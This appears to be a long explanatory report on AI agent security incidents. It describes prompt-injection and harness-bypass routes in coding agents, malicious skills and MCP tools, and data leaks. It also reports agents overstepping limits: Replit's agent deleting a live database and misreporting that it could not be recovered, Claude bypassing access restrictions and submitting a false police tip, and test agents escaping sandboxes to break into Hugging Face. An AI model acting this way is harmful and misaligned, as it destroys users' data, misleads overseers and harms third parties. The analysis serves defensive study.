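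Google's advisory also covers a second fault, which did depend on the model. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every tool call automatically, and project owners were supposed to be able to limit it with a list of permitted commands. In that mode the program ignored the details of the list, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted all commands. Google had recommended a strict list to people whose agents sorted public issues, so owners who followed that advice had less protection than they expected.

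Google had also tried to keep secrets from the agent by removing the access tokens from the copy of the runner's settings given to the process that ran its commands. But the original copy remained in the parent process, where the agent could read it. According to the notes on the talk, Meged could use a single issue to obtain the CI secrets and permission to change Gemini CLI's own repository. An attacker with that permission could have added malicious code to a program that many people install.

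Google published the advisory on 24 April 2026, and the CVE record followed two months later. The fixes are in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub Action. Headless mode now loads a folder's settings only if the folder has been explicitly trusted, and the program enforces the list of permitted commands even when it approves calls automatically.

These changes broke some existing workflows, and Google warned that some might fail without an error message. An owner can restore the old behaviour by declaring the folder trusted. Google's advisory describes this as suitable for work from known collaborators and asks other owners to read its security guidance first. The new default is much safer, but an owner rushing to fix a broken workflow could declare the folder trusted without reading the guidance.

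There is no sign that criminals exploited either CVE before publication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either on the days their records appeared in June. Those entries predate the Black Hat talk, so they cannot show whether anyone tried the attacks after the details became public.

### Codex: one run writes instructions for the next

OpenAI used a workflow that ran Codex twice to look for duplicate issues in its own repository. The first run read the issue, which a stranger might have written, so OpenAI gave that run few permissions. The second run had a token for making changes on GitHub. The workflow checked the first run's answer before the second run.

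Both runs used the same working folder, and Codex loads a file called AGENTS.md from that folder as instructions. An issue containing injected instructions could make the first run write this file. The second run then read the attacker's text as instructions and had the token to act on them. The check between the runs looked only at the first run's answer, so it could not detect a change to the file. Codex's sandbox already protected git hooks, small scripts that git runs automatically, because of this danger, but it did not protect AGENTS.md.

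OpenAI did not treat this as a product vulnerability and issued no CVE or patched version. Novee says OpenAI's position was that the sandbox had worked as documented. OpenAI did change its workflow. 송 reports that the two runs are now separate jobs and that Codex runs without administrator rights in a read-only sandbox. OpenAI's guidance now describes instruction files in a repository as untrusted input and recommends making Codex the last step of a job.

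Accounts differ on whether the product itself changed. The notes on the talk list AGENTS.md among the files that OpenAI now protects, while 송 describes only a new workflow and new documentation. If OpenAI repaired only its own workflow, customers who copied the old two-run design remain exposed until they read the guidance and separate the runs.

Meged sees the same pattern in all three products: one part of the harness marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that mark to give it more power than the mark was meant to allow. The pattern fits Codex very well but fits the mismatched lists in Claude Code less well, since those look more like a simple omission. Meged advises finding everything a product labels "safe" or "pre-approved" and tracing what later happens to it. Meged also tells customers to "read the defaults, not the documentation", because they seldom see these decisions.

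### Forged clicks and false metadata

A harness may also ask the user to confirm an action, which helps only if the answer comes from the user. In July 2026, researchers reported that another browser extension could forge a user's click in Claude for Chrome, the extension Claude uses to operate web pages. This type of error is a failure to verify where a command came from. Browsers distinguish a click made by a script from one made with a mouse, but a program has to check for the difference.

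An extension with few permissions of its own could in this way use Claude's, which might include access to any site where the user was logged in. The danger depended partly on whether Claude for Chrome had to ask for approval before acting, which would normally have given the user a chance to notice and refuse. The "Act without asking" setting removes that step, so with it on, a forged click could lead straight to an action.

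Another July 2026 paper describes *agent data injection*, an attack that supplies an agent with false metadata (information about a piece of data, such as who wrote it or where it came from). The attack needs no forged click or injected instruction. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to apply any fix the project's lead developer has approved. A stranger posts a comment formatted so that its second half looks like a separate comment, with the lead developer's name at the top and a few words of approval. If the model treats this as a real comment, it follows the user's instruction and applies the stranger's fix.

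Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text does not address this attack, because the comment contains no command, but the cause is the same as in ordinary prompt injection. GitHub stores an author's name separately from the text of a comment, but the model's context does not keep them separate. The harness could avoid the problem in this example by looking up the author itself and refusing the action if the name does not match.

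### Skills from public marketplaces

An attacker may not need to get past these checks if the user installs an add-on the attacker wrote. A *skill* is an add-on made of instructions and code that extends an agent, for example by teaching it to produce reports in a company's format. The agent reads the instructions into its context and can run the code with its own permissions. Installing a skill therefore requires about as much trust in its author as installing a program.

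*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) examined the safety of 31,132 skills, out of 42,447 collected from two marketplaces. Its scanner used static analysis, which searches code and text for risky patterns without running anything, and a language model that classified what each skill did.

The scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. Patterns that could leak data appeared in 13.3%, patterns that could give a skill more privileges than it should have in 11.8%, and severe patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2%. The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high in skills that included scripts as in skills that contained only instructions.

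In the researchers' validation, the scanner's precision was 86.7%, so about 13 in every 100 skills it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 82.5%, so it missed about 17 in every 100 vulnerable skills. These errors nearly cancel out. If the validation sample was typical, the corrected share of vulnerable skills is 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or about 27%.

The larger uncertainty is what counts as a "vulnerability". A scanner that does not run a skill cannot show that anyone could exploit it, and some skills have good reasons to send data to an outside service. The figure also counts unused and popular skills equally. It is good evidence that the marketplaces contained many careless skills and some that were probably hostile, but it does not mean that a typical user had a one-in-four chance of harm from each installation.

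### Approved once, changed later

Reviewing a skill or tool before installing it helps only as long as the skill or tool stays the same. With the Model Context Protocol, tools may run on someone else's server, which supplies the descriptions that go into the model's context. A malicious description can therefore work as a prompt injection even if the agent never calls the tool.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which a tool's description changes after the user approves it. The researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers. One gave it access to the user's WhatsApp messages, and the other, which the researchers had written, offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. The user approved this tool. When its server later restarted, it supplied a new description containing instructions for the model to send the user's message history to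 another phone number through the WhatsApp tool.

The WhatsApp server itself was not flawed; it sent a message when the agent requested it. The agent asked the user to approve that message, but the approval window left most of the stolen text out of view. A careful user might still have noticed the unfamiliar number. The demonstration shows that approving one tool can affect what the agent does with another, but not how often users would miss the number.

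Project folders present the same problem. The researcher Kevin Breen found that when Claude Code starts in a trusted folder, it reads a settings file there and launches any local MCP server listed in it. According to 송, this happens before the user has typed a prompt or approved a command. If a malicious pull request changes the file and the change reaches a developer's computer, the next session can run the attacker's program. Anthropic responded that Claude Code was working as designed.

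Anthropic's position has some merit, because someone who trusts a project often runs its code anyway, and a malicious change to that code could do the same damage. But a developer who opens a folder to review a change may not have decided to run it yet, and the original approval was for different contents. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how trust persists in the same way in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Mindgard recommends tying approval to the content that will run, for instance with a hash, and asking again whenever that content changes.

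Git has settings files too, and some settings name programs for git to run. An ordinary git download does not copy another person's settings, so an attacker usually has to deliver the whole folder, perhaps as an archive. If a coding agent then uses git inside the folder, it may start the attacker's program without running any command that looks suspicious. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* reported eight flaws of this kind across seven coding agents. Four of the flaws had no patch at the time.

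## How do assistants leak data through ordinary software faults?

An AI assistant is also a web service, with user accounts, databases, caches and a share button. Any of these can fail and leak data even when the model works correctly. Some of these leaks involve no attacker, and in others the attacker doesn't need to influence the model.

### One customer's data shown to another

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library its servers used to read user information from a cache. The cache is a fast store that lets the servers avoid looking everything up in the main database.

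The library kept a set of open connections to the cache and reused each one after a request finished. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection and went to the next request that used it. The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but when it was of the expected type, the server accepted one person's data as another's. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a change that caused many more cancellations.

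After taking ChatGPT offline, OpenAI found that the same fault could have revealed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes far fewer people had their details seen, because someone else had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours.

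OpenAI supplied a patch for the library and made its own servers check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The second measure is more valuable because it would catch the same mix-up even if something else caused it.

Asana, the project-management software company, had a similar leak in the MCP server it launched on 1 May 2025 to let customers query their projects from AI applications. On 4 June it discovered that the server could show one organisation's data to another. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. According to UpGuard (2025), the permissions of the MCP users involved limited what could leak.

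SANS's *NewsBites* reports that Asana shut the server down from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. Lyons notes in *The Register* that Asana did not explain the coding error in its incident report.

### A leak or an invention?

A stranger's chat title that appears in the wrong account clearly came from another user. It is harder to tell whether personal details in model-generated text belong to a real person, because models can invent detailed, plausible records of people who don't exist.

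In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like another person's medical information during ordinary use of ChatGPT. Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug bounties, first closed the report as "not reproducible". It reopened the case after an internal review at OpenAI confirmed an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, gave it the top priority rating and paid $2,000.

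Uzonyi writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic, but he reports in the same document that OpenAI did not confirm that the content belonged to another user, or even that it was personal information. The case is therefore good evidence of a fault, but much weaker evidence that the data described a real patient. Uzonyi suggests that a shared cache may have mixed two users' prompts, or that a document search may not have been limited to the user's own files. He could not test either explanation because he had no access to OpenAI's systems.

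Uzonyi mainly recommends that vendors compare the reported text with their real records before closing such a report. This makes sense because repeating the prompt cannot settle the matter. A failed attempt would be expected whether the text was a rare leak or an invention. Uzonyi adds that specific, consistent details should count as a sign of a leak, but models produce such details easily, so they are little more than a reason to check the records.

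On 5 June 2026, several Claude models malfunctioned for about three hours, and some customers said they had received answers to other people's prompts. cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes these reports as consistent with a fault like the one at OpenAI in 2023, but notes that Anthropic has not confirmed any exposure. cside sells monitoring software for web pages, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic's incident report described elevated errors and did not mention customer data, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*.

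### Confidentiality labels that Copilot ignored

A company can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to stop certain software from processing labelled material. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails anyway if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent mail can contain whole threads, including other people's messages.

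Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* says customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" and sent a configuration update to business customers worldwide. A notice about the problem also appeared on a support site for NHS workers in England, and the NHS told the BBC that no patient information had been exposed. Microsoft's public statement did not include the number of affected customers.

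Microsoft said in that statement, quoted in GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*, that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This is hard to reconcile with its own notice that Copilot had processed these emails even where a policy was in place. Microsoft also said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. If so, the fault was milder than Asana's, since people mostly received summaries of emails they had written themselves.

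It still mattered, because some companies use labels to keep material such as legal advice away from AI systems altogether. Labels also limit what an injection such as EchoLeak can steal, but only if they keep labelled email out of Copilot's context.

### Shared conversations in search results

Most chat services have a share button that copies a conversation to its own web page, which anyone with the address can read. Users typically send the address to one person or a small group, and many did not expect a search engine to list the page.

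ChatGPT made a conversation searchable on Google only if the user ticked an extra box (Windows Central, *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*). Fast Company still found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025), and later reports put the total at almost 100,000. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the "short-lived experiment" had made it too easy to share things by accident. The exposure came from a design that many users misunderstood, not from malfunctioning code.

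Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, apparently gave its users less warning. Its share button automatically published a link to the conversation on Grok's website, where search engines could find it. Fortune (2025) reported in August that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. They included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password.

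Shared Claude conversations also appeared in search results in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that listed many of them. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reports that some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a directory of chats, that nobody can guess the links, and that people who share a conversation are making it public. The results soon disappeared from Google, but many of the links still worked.

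Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a search engine could have found the links wherever users had posted them. It is less convincing as a defence of the design, because Claude conversations had appeared in Google the year before and Anthropic already had evidence that people misread the button.

Shared links can also endanger the person who opens them. In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs reported that a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the browser of a logged-in reader. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) traces the flaw to a library for typing mathematics, which accepted commands without proper checks. The code could copy all the reader's private conversations and use the service's internal tools in the reader's name. The researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts and reported it on 18 October.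 OpenAI fixed it on its servers by 26 October and paid the researchers $5,000.

### Databases and control panels left open

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and exchange messages. It launched in late January 2026, and its founder said that AI had written all of the code. Within days, the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's entire database.

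Moltbook's web pages contained a database key. Supabase, the database service, designs such keys to be public, and they are safe if the owner also sets rules for which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook had not set these rules, so anyone with the key could access the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* counts 1.5 million access tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations among the exposed data. The tokens belonged to agents with only about 17,000 human owners, which is a better guide than the token count to how many people the leak affected.

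Moltbook's repair took four rounds over about three hours. After the first, visitors could no longer read the most sensitive tables, but they could still edit any post on the site. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have edited them to plant prompt injections. Wiz changed one post to confirm the problem, and Moltbook blocked such edits in the third round. Wiz then found more exposed tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses, and Moltbook secured them in the fourth round.

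Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and connect to email, calendars and smart-home devices. By default, its control panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Some owners changed this setting. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 panels that anyone on the internet could reach on 31 January 2026.

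Most of those panels still required a token for access. But GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2 that weakened this protection. When a token was present, the software could skip its check on the connecting device without validating the token. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, so the panels Censys counted in January must all have predated the fix. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaw by 9 March.

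Later counts vary a lot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed installations and judged that 63% of those it observed were vulnerable. longform.social compares a SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 from February with 63,070 that Censys confirmed on 31 March, and attributes the gap to different methods. These figures cover installations that strangers could reach, and the number they actually entered is unknown.

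A later case involved 302.ai, a company that offers access to several vendors' models through one service. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that the company had left a storage area open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) gives a total of 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed any malicious access. Customers of such a service depend on its security as well as the model vendor's.

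### Why a familiar fault does more damage in an assistant

Open databases and misdirected cache entries are much older than chatbots, but the data they expose has changed. Nolan observes that people use chatbots to think out loud about their work, health and legal problems, so a shared chat is usually more sensitive than a shared document. A chat can also run for many pages, and details that reveal little separately may together identify the writer.

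Assistants also bring together data that other programs keep separate. A fault in a calendar program exposes appointments, while a stranger who gets into an OpenClaw panel may reach the owner's calendar, email and front-door lock. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists stored memories and tool credentials as two things that make an agent a greater privacy risk than a model that only answers questions. Leaked credentials can also expose accounts at other companies. Some of Moltbook's private messages contained working keys for OpenAI accounts, whose only connection to Moltbook was that agents had discussed them there.

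### Easier to repair than prompt injection

The rule that each of these products should have enforced is usually simple to state, such as that users may read only their own records or that Copilot may not process a labelled email. Ordinary code can enforce such a rule, and a developer can test it by logging in as one user and requesting another's data. The request should fail every time, however the attacker words it. After Moltbook's third repair, Wiz found that it could no longer change the post it had edited earlier. That one failed attempt was good evidence that the rule was working, and much stronger evidence than a single refusal from a model given an injected instruction would be.

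Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs because each one fixed only the tables and permissions that Wiz had found so far. OpenClaw's login checks also failed more than once. GCVE lists a fault, fixed in version 2026.2.21, that let attackers on a trusted network reach some parts of the control panel without a token or password.

Faults that depend on timing are harder to test. In the 2023 ChatGPT leak, each connection had only a small chance of returning the wrong data, so a developer could have repeated a request many times and seen nothing wrong. The ownership check that OpenAI added is easier to test, because a developer can give it another user's data and confirm that it rejects the data.

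Some leaks combine a software fault with an agent's tendency to follow an attacker's instructions. In September 2026, Check Point Research described a way to steal data from one ChatGPT account by using another. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, ChatGPT's agents ran in containers that shared an internal service, which an attacker could use to pass instructions to an agent in someone else's account. OpenAI closed that route between accounts, but the agent may still follow similar instructions in an email or on a web page.

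## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can do serious harm if its model chooses a damaging action during ordinary work, even when the software works as designed, the user is honest and nobody is attacking. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them had no attacker.

### The Replit deletion

Replit's coding agent builds software from customers' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. SFist (2025) quotes one of these instructions, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

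During the freeze, the agent ran commands that deleted the production database, which held the live site's data. Developers normally work on a separate database of test data, so they can empty a table without affecting the live site. The agent's development work used the same database as the live site. The agent also had the production credentials and a task that seemed to require changing the database, so only Lemkin's instructions protected the data.

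When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". Tom's Hardware reports that it also rated the disaster 95 out of 100. These statements are weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text, and people often explain their mistakes by writing that they panicked.

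The agent also said, incorrectly, that a rollback to an earlier version of the database was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin's posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, record that the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

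Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. That accusation rests on his own posts, but other coding agents have also given false accounts of their work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents had severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert.

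Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit had already started to separate development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code.

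The separation addresses the cause most directly, because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction. The planning mode could similarly enforce a code freeze, which in Lemkin's project had apparently been only an instruction in the agent's context.

### DataTalks.Club and other wrong targets

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how the agent instead deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering.

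The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of everything it manages, and its destroy command deletes whatever the file lists. Grigorev had put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform. Claude had advised keeping them separate, but sharing would save $5 to $10 a month.

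The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. On the new one, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources.

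Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then stopped deleting items individually and ran the destroy command, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler". With the current file, the command would have removed the duplicates. The old file listed the course platform, so the command deleted that platform's database, network and servers.

The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The deletion also removed its automatic backups. Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to the cost of the service. Amazon's staff then found a backup that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

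A small setup mistake on a new laptop only partly explains the deletion, though Fortune (2026) called it the root cause in March. The missing file had at first produced only duplicates. For the deletion to happen, the agent also had to restore the old file and then run a command whose effect depended on it.

Grigorev accepts the blame for delegating these commands and for relying on backups he had not fully tested. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and has a program restore one every night to check that it works. He also reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself instead of letting Claude Code run them.

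Wang and colleagues call this type of cause a "wrong target", meaning that the agent acts on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount. In another example, a user reported that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, copied empty placeholder files while reorganising documents stored in Apple's iCloud, then deleted the originals. A third agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent cryptocurrency worth about $441,000 instead of a small tip to a stranger who had asked for money, because it had the amount in the wrong unit. Copying files before deleting them and sending a small tip are both reasonable, but each agent was mistaken about what it was handling.

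### A forgotten instruction and published screenshots

Lemkin's agent broke a rule it had received many times, but an assistant can also lose a rule. In 2026, a safety director at Meta told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. According to Wang and colleagues, the assistant lost this instruction when it compacted its context, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

Each email an assistant reads adds to its context, so a long inbox makes it more likely that the history will be compacted, or replaced with a shorter version, partway through the job. The user's instruction was an ordinary part of that history. The shorter version evidently kept the task of clearing the inbox but left out the condition attached to it.

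Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully would not solve this problem, because compaction had removed the instruction from the model's context. A permission to read mail but not delete it would have stayed in force, since the mail program enforces permissions outside that context.

In another group of incidents, coding agents uploaded internal screenshots to public repositories through employees' own GitHub accounts. The company Glow Security named the problem PixelLeak. Programmers often share screenshots to show colleagues what a change looks like, and an agent doing the same work has a similar reason to upload them. Companies normally expect employees to check before making internal images public, but the agents could publish them without asking anyone.

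Wang and colleagues attribute the leaks to "unchecked authority", their term for when an agent takes a high-impact action for which a human process would require confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions. The agents used accounts that were allowed to publish, so the leaks could happen without a database or repository malfunctioning, and GitHub would have had little reason to block the uploads.

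### Anthropic's evaluations and internal use

The people in these cases were using agents for their own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers two other settings, Anthropic's tests of its models and its staff's work with Claude.

Anthropic groups the actions into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

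Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database "without paying the fee". Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

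The false police tip had a different explanation. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and completed the tip form, leaving the name and contact fields empty. It wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change its view.

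*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police later found the submission marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. The harm was therefore small, but if the invented tip had passed the spam filter, it could have wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. The police say the company notified them nine days later, on 7 October, though Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the tip, so faster reporting alone would have made little difference.

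Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and is moving its internal agents to infrastructure with stronger containment. It is also changing its training, but acknowledges that alignment training alone is not yet enough. When Anthropic tested new software to block such actions, it stopped every case in the report, but this is weaker evidence that it would stop actions Anthropic has not seen before.

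The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that, as far as it knows, none involved customer data. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have limited means of checking its assessment. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

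These cases cannot show how often Claude does similar things for customers. Few customers would ask an agent to invent tasks for random websites, so the police tip may have resulted from the unusual test. The statistics project is closer to ordinary use, because a customer could give an agent a similar research task and the agent might find the same sort of exposed token.

### The Hugging Face break-in

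A test can also cause serious harm outside the company that runs it. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in an evaluation called ExploitGym, launching tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Wang and colleagues summarise what happened next, drawing on reports by the companies and by METR, an independent evaluator that read the agents' messages.

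Some agents had impossible tasks. They looked for a way to cheat through a shared internal service and noticed agents in other sandboxes. One agent opened a message board, where about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to gain full internet access and, over five days, broke into several outside computers on the way to Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

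OpenAI said the agent was apparently looking for answers to the test. If so, the attack was a way to complete its assigned task. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in even though no human attacker directed it.

The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test environment. In its 9 September assessment of these cases, Anthropic wrote that the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task. It also wrote that they did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide evidence.

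Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The distinction is reasonable, since most customers never request such actions. But confusion between a simulation and the real world does not fully explain what happened. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions.

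### Useful steps and unnecessary authority

In nearly all of these cases, the harmful step was a way to complete the assigned task. Grigorev had asked Claude to delete things, and the state agency's database held the data that the researcher's project needed. This can make a mistake hard to recognise. Grigorev let Claude continue because its explanation for using the destroy command looked logical. A filter for injected instructions would not have helped, because there were none.

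Many of the agents also had more authority than their tasks required. Replit's agent needed a database for development, but not the live one. The OpenClaw assistant had to read emails to suggest which to delete, but did not need permission to delete them. Anthropic could have tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on copies of web pages, where submitting a form would not have affected the police.

The DataTalks.Club case is less straightforward because the task required Claude to delete duplicates, which it couldn't have done without permission to delete. The problem was that the same access also covered the course platform. Grigorev is now considering separate AWS accounts for development and production on his new site. Both this and the separate setup that Claude recommended before the deletion would cost some money and be less convenient.

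Limiting an agent's permissions also has less effect when the agent can acquire new ones. Claude found the token for the state agency's database on a public page. The ExploitGym agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it through a vulnerability that OpenAI did not know about. In both cases, a list of the permissions the developers had granted would have understated what the agents could do.

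## What do incident records show, and can their explanations be tested?

Single cases cannot show which failures are common or whether the usual explanations for them are right. Several public records list AI failures, but their criteria for inclusion differ, and none includes tests of the explanations it contains.

### Three public records

The AI Incident Database covers harm from all kinds of AI, including robotaxis and deepfakes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. By default, they exclude security demonstrations that harmed nobody. The database records allegations without judging whether they are true.

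*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The registry covers only agents and other autonomous systems. It accepts demonstrations but labels each record by whether a real party suffered harm. Curators must retrieve a source for every record and quote a sentence from it, which shows that somebody made the claim but not that it is correct. The authors disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

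Enkrypt AI describes its *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) as "CVE for agent incidents" on the registry's website. The CVE system covers only weaknesses in products, so it excludes an agent's ordinary mistakes. A weakness may also go without a CVE if the vendor decides it is not a vulnerability, as OpenAI did with the Codex attack shown at Black Hat.

Two of the best-known cases of 2025 show the difference.

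| Record | Replit deletion | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident 1152 | Left out by default, as a demonstration without known harm |
| Agent Incident Registry | Listed as realised harm | Listed as demonstrated only |
| CVE | No natural place for it | CVE-2025-32711 |

Totals from these records are easy to misread because, as Enkrypt AI points out, counts track who publishes rather than who gets attacked. In the Agent Incident Registry, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. Only 5 of the 285 records that come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involve such harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. The 38% therefore mostly reflects how many researchers' reports the curators found. One security blog, Embrace The Red, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Excluding those 75 records raises the share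 with realised harm in that group from 24% to 31%.

The records also contain little about causes. Kumar and colleagues found that the sources for 390 of their 487 records contained no information about how any safeguard had performed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes are inadequate for understanding agent incidents, and that structured information such as the user's prompts would help.

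### From 253 reports to 199 incidents

In November 2026 Wang and colleagues published the first attempt to test the explanations in bulk. Their system, ROGUE-AI, is a chain of AI agents that search for reports, check them and rebuild the incidents as experiments.

Six rounds of web searches produced 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. An agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. It confirmed 168 records unchanged and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Some of those errors may have come from the search agents rather than the press. Two records conflicted with their sources. One was based on a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed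 the deletion to human error. The remaining seven records were unconfirmed.

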